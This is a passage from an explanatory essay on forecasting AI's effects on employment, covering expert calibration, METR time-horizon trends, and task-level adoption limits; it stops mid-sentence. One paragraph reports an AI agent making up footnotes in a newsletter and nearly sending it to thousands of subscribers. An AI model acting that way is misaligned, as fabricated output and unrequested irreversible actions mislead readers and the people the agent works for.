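Cues can be reliable without making the outcome certain. Poker players can develop real skill even though they often lose hands they played well. Stock pickers have a harder task, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and his hunches came true because he spread the disease with his unwashed hands.

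You can't tell from an expert's confidence whether the two conditions hold. People feel confident when their information fits together into a consistent story, even if the information is thin or repetitive, and a lucky guess feels the same as a skilled judgement. Professionals can also be skilled at only part of their work. Auditors, for example, may judge unpaid bills well but be much worse at spotting fraud. Geoffrey Hinton similarly went beyond his expertise when he advised people to stop training radiologists.

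### Next year's models and the next decade's jobs

AI researchers are fairly well placed to learn to predict what next year's models will do. Performance has tended to improve steadily as developers use more computing power, and researchers see new models tested every few months. Someone who expects the next model to stop making a certain kind of programming error soon finds out whether they were right. AI Digest's respondents, many of whom followed such results, made mostly accurate forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025.

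But they don't get much practice. Chess masters need about 10,000 hours of practice, while a researcher who has watched one new model every three months for five years has seen only twenty models. New training methods can also change the patterns that researchers learned from earlier models. And the feedback can be misleading. Sarma and colleagues note that test questions have leaked into the data used to train models. A researcher who sees the resulting high score may learn to expect abilities that the model doesn't have.

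Conditions are much worse for predicting employment. Someone who forecasts in 2026 that AI will halve the number of paralegals by 2031 has to wait five years for the answer. Even then, it may be hard to tell whether AI or a recession caused any decline. A career may include only two or three technologies as important as the personal computer, far too few to learn from by experience.

Kahneman and Klein treat long-term political forecasting as practically impossible. Employment is probably more predictable, since routine office work has declined for decades and official projections usually get the direction right. But economists found those patterns by studying statistics, and an AI researcher doesn't learn them by training models.

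Some hunches about jobs pass both tests. A manager at a law firm who has tried several drafting programs learns within weeks whether each one saves time, so her feeling about the next program is worth hearing. But her experience comes from only one firm. Managers can also repeat the typhoid doctor's mistake. If an executive expects AI to replace the support staff and lays them off for that reason, the jobs will disappear whether or not AI can do the work.

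### Tetlock's study of experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from 284 experts in politics, universities, business and journalism, and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. A review of *Superforecasting*, a later book he co-wrote, puts the total at 82,361 predictions, while Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives about 28,000. The larger number probably counts each rating separately, because the experts rated three possible outcomes for each question, as Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*.

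The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Philip Tetlock said in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events experts considered 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. He also found that, beyond a basic minimum, knowing more about world politics increased experts' overconfidence more than their accuracy, according to Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2006).

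Simple rules have done well against experts in other fields too. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgements with those of formulas. The formulas were better in 63 studies, the professionals were better in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. The formulas' main advantage is that they use even weak clues the same way every time, while a person who sees the same case twice may reach two different conclusions.

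Tetlock's experts differed most in how they thought. He called those who explained events with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports figures from Tetlock's book in which hedgehogs scored worse than random guessing. CXO Advisory adds that hedgehogs were more likely to predict too much change, and that foxes did better but were still much less accurate than formal statistical models. A forecaster of AI's effect on jobs could be a hedgehog by basing every prediction on the idea that intelligence is all an economy needs, or on the idea that technology always creates more jobs than it destroys.

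Famous experts were less accurate than obscure ones. Louis Menand's review of the book, quoted in Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about “Experts”*, made this sound like a strong rule, but Overcoming Bias describes the correlation as mild. A mild correlation is a poor reason to dismiss a particular famous person, though a better one for not giving a forecast extra weight just because the speaker is well known.

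Collins reports that other people did worse than the experts, so the study doesn't show that expertise is worthless. Collins also mentions the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the test was harsh. People may know a lot about politics and still score close to chance on questions that are hard for everyone.

### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's next large study, the Good Judgment Project, was more encouraging. He led it with Barbara Mellers, and it won the forecasting tournament that US intelligence researchers ran from 2011 to 2015. The project's researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training in probability (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). After the first year, they put the most accurate 2%, whom they called superforecasters, into elite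 teams.

The table gives average Brier scores for the second year on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, where someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

| Group | Forecasts in a question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
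| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.46 is equivalent to giving the correct answer a 52% chance, and 0.07 to giving it 81%. Superforecasters were already more accurate in the first week than untrained individuals were in the last. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, so the table doesn't show how much of their accuracy came from talent rather than effort and good teammates.

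Training had a smaller benefit. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved scores by 6 to 12% in each of the four years. Trained forecasters also reported which of ten principles they had used. Only the use of comparison classes was significantly linked to better accuracy, although questions with an obvious comparison class may simply be easier.

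Good forecasters also updated often. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, estimated how the habits of 515 of the project's forecasters related to their scores. An average untrained forecaster, who made 1.7 forecasts per question and changed the forecast by 20 percentage points at each revision, would score 0.36.

| Change in habit | Estimated Brier score |
|---|---|
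| 1.1 forecasts per question | 0.39 |
| 2.8 forecasts per question | 0.33 |
| Revisions of 31 points | 0.39 |
| Revisions of 10 points | 0.33 |

However, small revisions were mainly a sign of skill, not its cause. People who made them had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with revisions 20 to 30% larger, the scores improved by only 0.3%. Frequent updaters started no more accurate than others but outperformed them as news arrived. Forecasters who failed to update could be badly overconfident. Mellers and colleagues found that "100%" forecasts made early in the period a question was open were right only about 70% of the time.

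In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2025), Hauenstein and colleagues dispute the benefits of teams and training. They argue that participants' choices about which questions to answer, and when, explain much of the improvement. When they accounted for these choices, the effects shrank, disappeared or reversed. In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replies that choosing questions and timing well is part of being a good forecaster. She proposes a joint experiment in which everyone answers the same questions during the same period.

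Because the project assigned people at random, training and teams probably caused the better scores. The dispute is about how they did so, which matters for job forecasts because a student who must decide now whether to become a paralegal can't switch to an easier question or wait until 2030 to answer.

The project's questions also had short deadlines, generally between a month and a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The project's results are good evidence that people can learn to forecast events of that kind, but superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament.

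### Narrow ranges and fast growth

When experts give a range for a prediction, it is usually too narrow, which psychologists call overprecision. In April 2020 researchers asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, for four numerical predictions about how COVID-19 would develop by the end of the year. For each, the experts gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports that, on average, only 1.8 of an expert's four ranges (45%) contained the answer. Members of the public did worse.

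A listener can correct for this by widening the range. If forecasting errors follow a bell curve, ranges that contain the answer 45% of the time need to be about 1.9 times as wide to contain it 75% of the time. If an expert with that record predicts that AI will match paralegals at all their tasks between 2030 and 2034, the corrected range would be roughly 2028 to 2036.

Widening the range isn't enough when the errors are mostly on one side, as they were for the COVID-19 experts, who substantially underestimated the pandemic. One possible reason is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps multiplying. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people rapidly growing series of numbers and asked them to continue the pattern. Their answers were usually far too low.

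Suppose the length of task that an AI system can handle starts at one hour and doubles every six months. After a year it is four hours. Someone who expects the same three-hour gain every year will predict ten hours after three years, but doubling gives 64. AI Digest's respondents may have made a milder version of this mistake when they underestimated AI companies' revenue.

This bias makes intuition a poor guide to fast trends, but it doesn't show that a particular trend will continue. People who know about it can make the opposite mistake and assume that every rising curve will keep doubling. The 2022 panel overestimated carbon capture, so its members did not always underestimate growth.

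### Correcting a speaker's confidence

A speaker's past forecasts are the best guide to how much weight their confidence deserves. If 55% of the claims someone called 90% likely came true, a listener should read that person's next "90%" as roughly 55%. Forecasters' accuracy is stable enough to make this adjustment worthwhile. When Atanasov and colleagues randomly split forecasting questions into two halves, forecasters' scores on one half correlated at 0.75 with their scores on the other.

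The correction should be weaker when the record is short. One way to do this is to mix the speaker's record with the record of similar people:

corrected probability = (k × average for similar people + number that came true) / (k + number of claims)

Here k is the weight given to the average, measured in number of claims. The table uses an average of 70% because that is how often the "90%" claims of Tetlock's experts came true. It uses a k of 20, which is an invented value.

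| Speaker's past "90%" claims | How to read the next "90%" |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| 11 of 20 came true | 63% |
| 55 of 100 came true | 58% |
| 110 of 200 came true | 56% |

The claims in a track record have to be reasonably independent, and the record has to include the failures. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, tested how quickly a record becomes useful. Before any questions had resolved, intelligence tests and similar measures helped to predict who would be accurate. Once 20 questions had resolved, past performance was already the better guide. But until about 40 had resolved, the most informative part of that performance was how many forecasts a person had made, not how accurate they were. It is therefore worth checking whether someone with only a short record revises their forecasts.

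A forecaster's record in another field needs more caution. Someone whose "90%" claims about benchmark scores came true 55% of the time may be right much less often when claiming that employment in an occupation will halve, because such large declines are rare. The listener should start from how often confident claims about jobs have come true and adjust that figure only slightly for the benchmark record.

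Many prominent speakers have no usable track record. According to FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and those who do generally don't update them. A listener can still ask how often similar people make similar claims when the predicted change doesn't happen.

Suppose 3 of 100 occupations will halve in size within a decade, and well-known technologists have confidently predicted the collapse of all three. If they have also predicted the collapse of 20 of the other 97, only 3 of their 23 warnings, or 13%, will prove right. With only five false alarms, the figure would be 3 out of 8, or 38%. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation is Bayes' rule again.) Likewise, an economist who calls every occupation safe will usually be right, but those forecasts don't help anyone identify which occupations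 are in danger.

### What informal judgement can add

Experts sometimes notice things that aren't yet in any dataset. Klein's colleagues studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. The researchers asked them about particular cases and identified a set of warning signs. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults, and some were missing from the medical literature, so a formula based only on published signs would have missed them. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers used the signs to train new staff.

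People inside AI companies can have a similar advantage, because they use models before the public does. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts underestimated AI less than superforecasters did. But most insiders didn't foresee how fast AI would improve. Sarma and colleagues report that surveyed AI researchers' median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year. Insiders may also have money or reputations at stake.

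Formulas have weaknesses too. Kahneman and Klein say that a good formula needs a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Forecasts about AI that could do nearly any office job would meet neither requirement, so a formula based on past occupations could be as wrong as an experienced researcher.

The most useful response to an insider's hunch is to ask what it is based on. A researcher might say that AI will replace paralegals and, when pressed, explain that an unreleased model reviewed 200 contracts and made fewer errors than experienced lawyers. That is strong evidence about what the model can do, and others can check it when the model comes out. It is weak evidence about how quickly law firms will change their hiring, so a forecaster should raise the probability of the capability much more than the probability of the job losses. The researcher could also predict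 how the next model will do on a harder set of contracts, which would give her a track record within months.

Kahneman and Klein also recommend a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and each member spends two minutes writing down why. A forecaster who expects AI to replace paralegals could imagine that law firms still employ as many as ever in 2031, perhaps because clients insisted that a person check every document or because cheaper legal work attracted more clients. Someone who expects no change could imagine that half the jobs have gone and write down why.

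## How is a trend extrapolated with an honest margin of error?

A forecaster who feels that AI is improving quickly can turn the feeling into a rule and test it. Trend extrapolation has five steps:

1. Choose the measure and the period before seeing what forecast they produce.
2. Fit the trend on a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth makes a straight line.
3. Test the rule on past data that played no part in fitting it.
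4. Give a range based on the errors in that test, and widen it for more distant dates.
5. Name what could break the trend.

Past trends have helped predict the cost of many technologies, but an honest margin of error is often very wide. AI's performance on software tasks has improved so fast that forecasts only one year ahead can differ by a factor of three, depending on which past years the forecaster uses.

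### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, later the head of the chip company Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, or grow by about 40% a year. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" for any rule in which a technology improves by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which dates from 1936, relates cost to the total number of units ever made instead of to time. Each doubling of that total cuts the cost of a unit by the same percentage.

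Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast when production grows at a steady rate. Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of total production, and total production doubles every three years. Cost then falls by about 7% a year, which matches the constant yearly fall that Moore's law describes. If a factory boom made total production double every year, Wright's law would imply a 20% yearly fall, while Moore's law would still imply 7%.

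*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law. When a forecast from one law was far off, the forecast from the other was usually off by a similar amount in the same direction. Wright's law also requires a forecast of future production, so Moore's law is often more convenient.

### From a trend to a range

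Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, added a margin of error to Moore's law. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + shock

The shocks accumulate. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels 10% more expensive than expected, the model starts next year's forecast from the higher price. A straight line fitted through all the past prices would instead imply that the price was about to drop back to the line, so it would understate the uncertainty about distant years.

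Suppose a forecaster has m past yearly changes, the shocks have a standard deviation of K, and the forecast is for t years ahead. The variance of the error, which is its average squared size, is:

error variance = K² × (t + t²/m)

The first term, t, comes from future shocks. The second, t²/m, comes from not knowing the true average change, since a small error in a line's slope produces a large error far from the data. More past data shrinks the second term but not the first.

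For example, suppose a technology's log cost has fallen by 0.10 a year for 30 years, with K = 0.15, which are close to the values for solar panels. In ten years the log cost should fall by 1, and because e^−1 is 0.37, the central forecast is 37% of today's cost. The error variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/30) = 0.30, so the standard deviation is about 0.55. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations, or 1.07, each way. Converted back from logarithms, the range is 13% to 108% of today's cost.

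A forecaster who reported only the 37% would leave out the roughly 3% chance that the technology will cost more in ten years than it does now. With five years of past data instead of 30, the same formula gives a range from 7% to 184%.

### Testing the rule on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means using data up to a past date to forecast later years whose outcomes are already known. They used cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, many industrial chemicals and beer. For each possible starting year, they fitted the trend to the previous six years of data and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts.

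The errors grew as forecasts reached further ahead, in about the way the formula implied, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as it predicted. This is apparently because shocks tend to continue, so another good year often follows an unusually good one. A version of the formula that allows for this matched the errors well. The table applies both versions to the example above.

| Years ahead | Central forecast (share of today's cost) | 95% range, simple formula | 95% range if shocks tend to continue |
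|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 67% to 122% | 67% to 122% |
| 5 | 61% | 30% to 123% | 24% to 154% |
| 10 | 37% | 13% to 108% | 9% to 156% |
| 20 | 14% | 2% to 74% | 1% to 136% |

Without the hindcast, a forecaster would have used the third column and been overconfident about every date except the nearest.

The test was still somewhat favourable to the method. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They chose which to drop using each technology's whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. Even among the remaining 53, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast when the forecast looked more than 11 years ahead.

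Experts have sometimes done much worse than a simple trend. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. They also compared their own solar forecast with two sets of expert estimates. In the first set, individual experts' ranges for the cost of solar electricity looked narrow compared with the model's range for panels. In the second, experts gave probabilities of very cheap panels by 2030 that were similar to the model's. Farmer and Lafond recommend using expert forecasts and trend models side by side, which is sensible, especially since a trend rule also did better than individual participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

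### METR's time horizons

The most closely watched trend in AI comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes in 50% of attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI model's time horizon. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It does not measure how long a model can work alone, because AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the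 tasks they can do.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that they were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's new, harder tasks, the best public models reached time horizons of 27 hours.

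The forecast for the next year depends heavily on which doubling time continues. The table includes two estimates from ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Time horizon in November 2027, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's estimate of November 2026 | About 270 hours |
| 135 days | 2025, up to August | About 175 hours |
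| 185 days | 2024 | About 105 hours |
| 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | About 90 hours |

Because the results differ this much, a forecaster should choose the period first. In 2025 METR extended the seven-month trend and expected models to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. All four rates in the table still give an earlier date. Starting from 27 hours, models would reach 167 hours around September 2027 at the fastest rate and around June 2028 at the slowest.

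The starting figure is uncertain too. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A researcher who helped develop the measure wrote in January that people often overstate its precision, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% longer than the last one's.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the human completion times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human measurement for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's figure instead. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about these times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times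 too high or too low.

The trend is therefore much better established than any single point on it. If the 27-hour figure has an error of that size, next year's range has to include that error. The range runs from about 40 hours, if 27 is an overestimate and the longest doubling time holds, to more than 600, if 27 is an underestimate and the shortest holds. This still isn't a 95% range, because it assumes growth continues at one of the rates in the table.

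Farmer and Lafond's data are little help in narrowing the margin of error, because none of their technologies improved as fast as a trend that doubles every 3.6 months. Such a trend grows tenfold in a year, while the cost of DNA sequencing, their fastest-improving technology, fell by 57% in a typical year. In their data, faster improvement also tended to come with larger shocks.

Equal multiples of task length may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes, while longer tasks became steadily harder. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but a straight line on the chart can hide changes in how quickly the tasks get harder.

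### A forecast that changed in seven weeks

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how hard it is to combine a trend with a surprising new result. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast what it would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. She raised this to a median of 24 because progress might have accelerated, and gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

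In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who had since joined METR, decided in March that her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. In November, the best public models had a horizon of 27 hours, close to her original median.

The comparison is inexact because METR measured the 27 hours on a different set of tasks, and Cotra had warned that METR might not be able to build tests long enough to measure the true figure. She also had other reasons to revise, such as AI agents writing a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. But the 12-hour estimate had a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. That estimate deserved some weight, and her January range already included it.

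### Projecting ordinary office tasks to 2030

METR's tasks are mostly technical, and a computer can usually check the answers. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested a much wider range of work. They started with the US government's descriptions of occupations and used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They then gave 41 language models realistic examples of more than 6,600 of these tasks.

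People with experience in each job rated the results from 1 to 9, judging them as a manager would. A score of 7 meant the work met the minimum standard without edits, 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better. The table shows the results for all models, along with projections for the best models in 2030.

| Quality, with no human edits | Share of results, all models tested | Projected success rate of the best models by 2030 |
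|---|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient | 60% | 88% to 97% |
| At least average for a worker | 49.7% | 85% to 96% |
| Better than an average worker | 27% | 78% to 91% |

The projection continues a recent trend. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate at the minimum standard rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across tasks of different lengths, the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If the 30% failure rate keeps halving every two and a half years, it will be about 9% at the start of 2030, for a success rate of about 91%.

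The 88% to 97% range shows how the projection varies between short and long tasks, so it is not a margin of error. The trend covers only five quarterly changes, and Mertens and colleagues extend it at least 18 quarters. If Farmer and Lafond's formula applied here, more than three-quarters of the error variance would come from not knowing the true slope. Mertens and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound because they assume that the recent pace continues.

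The study also shows that a doubling time can sound more dramatic than the change it describes. By one measure, the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, even faster than in METR's tests. But the success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long, or about two points lower for each doubling in length. A model whose success rate rises from 60% to 69% in a year has therefore gained the equivalent of four or five doublings, but a worker would only notice that it succeeds at nine more tasks in every 100.

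Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide, because models improve gradually at tasks of every length. In the opposite pattern, a crashing wave, models quickly go from almost always failing at a group of tasks to almost always succeeding. METR's results look more like a crashing wave. A rising tide would give workers and governments more warning, but it would also affect more kinds of office work. The lowest success rate in any field, for legal tasks, was still 49.8%.

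### What can break a trend

Growth that eventually levels off can look exponential for a long time. Many technologies follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a limit. The next table shows three invented quantities that all start at 1 and at first roughly double every year.

| Year | No limit | Limit of 1,000 | Limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
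| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

In year 4, someone whose measurements could be off by a factor of two couldn't tell which curve they were on. By year 10, the largest figure is 11 times the smallest. METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its data because small differences early in the curve lead to very different limits. It has also seen no sign of a slowdown, which supports an exponential forecast for the next year or so but is weak evidence about 2035.

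A test can become too easy to measure further progress. METR's earlier set of tasks included only 19 estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least once. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on those tasks were unreliable. When a model passes nearly every task, the test can't measure how far its ability exceeds what the test requires, so a forecaster who sees scores level off near 100% may wrongly conclude that progress has stopped.

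Trends also depend on inputs that can run short. A hypothetical company that spends $1 billion on training this year and triples its spending every year would have to spend $243 billion five years from now. Mertens and colleagues list limits on computing power, slower hardware improvement and slower progress in training methods as reasons to expect a slowdown.

A trend can also accelerate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration was probably due to AI helping with AI research. If that continues, even a doubling time of 3.6 months could be too slow. According to METR, changing one assumption about how quickly growth accelerates can move the AI Futures Project's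 forecast for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

Sudden jumps also happen, but less often. AI Impacts searched for them in 37 technological trends and found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate. The first atomic bombs, for example, were thousands of times more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives. AI Impacts mostly chose trends in which people suspected a jump, so ordinary trends probably contain fewer. Farmer and Lafond's cost records include several clear changes of trend, and their hindcast errors include the effect of those changes. Farmer and Lafond concluded that such changes were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

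### When the measure isn't the outcome

A result for one kind of task may not carry over to another. METR found that time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but all three mostly covered programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train models on the results. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check.

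According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR ran new tests in which it asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

The gap between benchmarks and real work may be large even within software companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark horizons with OpenAI and Google data on their AI's performance in real internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those for Google's. The exact multiples are doubtful, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a different index of AI ability, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. But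 such errors would have to be very large to remove the gap.

The horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate, and a law firm couldn't leave contract review to a system that failed half the time unless it could check the work quickly. METR notes that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, far more than METR has. A forecast of AI's ability to do paralegal work should therefore use a measure as close as possible to that work, such as the share of real contracts that a system reviews without a serious mistake, even if the record is shorter and the range has to be wider.

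## Why does a forecast of capability not settle a forecast of job losses?

Suppose a trend continues as expected, and by 2028 an AI system can review contracts as well as an experienced paralegal. A forecaster still wouldn't know how many paralegals will have jobs in 2031. AI reduces employment in an occupation only if a whole chain of conditions holds:

1. The system can do the task.
2. It does the task reliably.
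3. It costs less than the worker, including the cost of checking its output.
4. The law permits its use, and firms adopt it.
5. Firms can split the task from the rest of the job.
6. Demand for the work doesn't grow enough to keep the workers employed.

Researchers have a lot of evidence about the first condition and much less about the last two.

### Reliable and cheap enough to use

By early 2026, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic professional tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that the economic effects were still small, and suggests that benchmark tasks may be tidier than real work. It therefore tests AI agents on three tasks from its writer's own job. One agent built a web interface for an economic model, but many of the model's predictions came out wrong. Another wrote an article, and after giving it about forty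 comments, the writer would still have preferred to start again. A third copied an article into newsletter software but made up the footnotes, and at one point hovered over the button that would have sent it to more than ten thousand subscribers.

Three tasks are a small sample, and models have improved since then. But Anthropic found in January 2026 that Claude succeeded less often on longer tasks, as models did in METR's tests. In radiology, Works in Progress's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* explains that developers often train models on clear images with an agreed diagnosis, which are the cases doctors find easiest.

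Reliability also affects cost, because someone has to find and fix the mistakes. Suppose a paralegal needs 60 minutes to review a contract herself and 15 minutes to check an AI's review, and has to redo the work whenever the AI fails. (These figures are invented.)

| AI failure rate | Average time per contract | Contracts reviewed per hour, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 minutes | 1.3 times as many |
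| 20% | 27 minutes | 2.2 times as many |
| 5% | 18 minutes | 3.3 times as many |
| 0% | 15 minutes | 4 times as many |

Even a perfect system only quadruples her output while she still has to check every contract.

Measured productivity gains have been smaller. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of generative AI and found gains of 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments. These studies used older models, and more than 70% of the experiments tested simple tasks, so they are weak evidence of how much current agents can raise productivity.

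Computing costs matter too, and they tend to rise with the value of the work. Anthropic (2026) found that conversations about marketing managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as much text processing as those about editors' tasks. Marketing managers earn roughly twice as much as editors, so computing cost about the same share of pay in both jobs.

### Exposure and observed use

Many AI systems that could save time still go unused. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found that language models could theoretically help with 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed use of Claude covered only 33%.

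The gap is real, but these two figures are a poor measure of its size. The theoretical figure comes from a 2023 study that counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took, even if the task still needed a person. Tasks got half credit if the model needed extra software. The observed figure leaves out work that people do with ChatGPT and Claude's other rivals, and gives only half credit when Claude assists a person instead of automating the task. When Anthropic later asked roughly 9,700 of its users how much of their work AI could do alone, their answers generally fell between the two measures. These users were not a representative sample, since regular Claude users probably find it more useful than others in their occupations do.

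Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that legal limits, missing software and the need for human checks all slow adoption. For example, a language model could help authorise drug refills, but they never saw Claude do this. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), published by OpenAI, gives the example of court reporters, who rank among the five most exposed occupations on some measures. Most jurisdictions, however, require a person to certify each transcript.

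Observed use may be more helpful than theoretical exposure for forecasting jobs. Anthropic's economists found that for each additional 10 percentage points of observed coverage, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' growth projection for an occupation was 0.6 points lower. Theoretical exposure alone had no such relationship. But this is only slight agreement with another forecast, and the Bureau's past projections were barely better than a simple rule.

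*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a survey in which 46% of US adults were already using language models at work by mid-2025. But an employee can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while a firm may take years to trust a system enough to change its staffing. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported at first, and 12% by the second year.

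### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most jobs combine several tasks. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. The employer can keep both tasks in one job and let the worker use AI, or give AI the task it can do and pay a person only for the other.

Garicano and his colleagues call a job's bundle of tasks weak if separating the tasks costs little, and strong if it costs too much. If the bundle is weak, the job shrinks, and workers lose out if demand for the product rises too little when prices fall. If the bundle is strong, AI makes the worker better at the job without removing her from it.

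In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano gives three reasons why a bundle might be strong:

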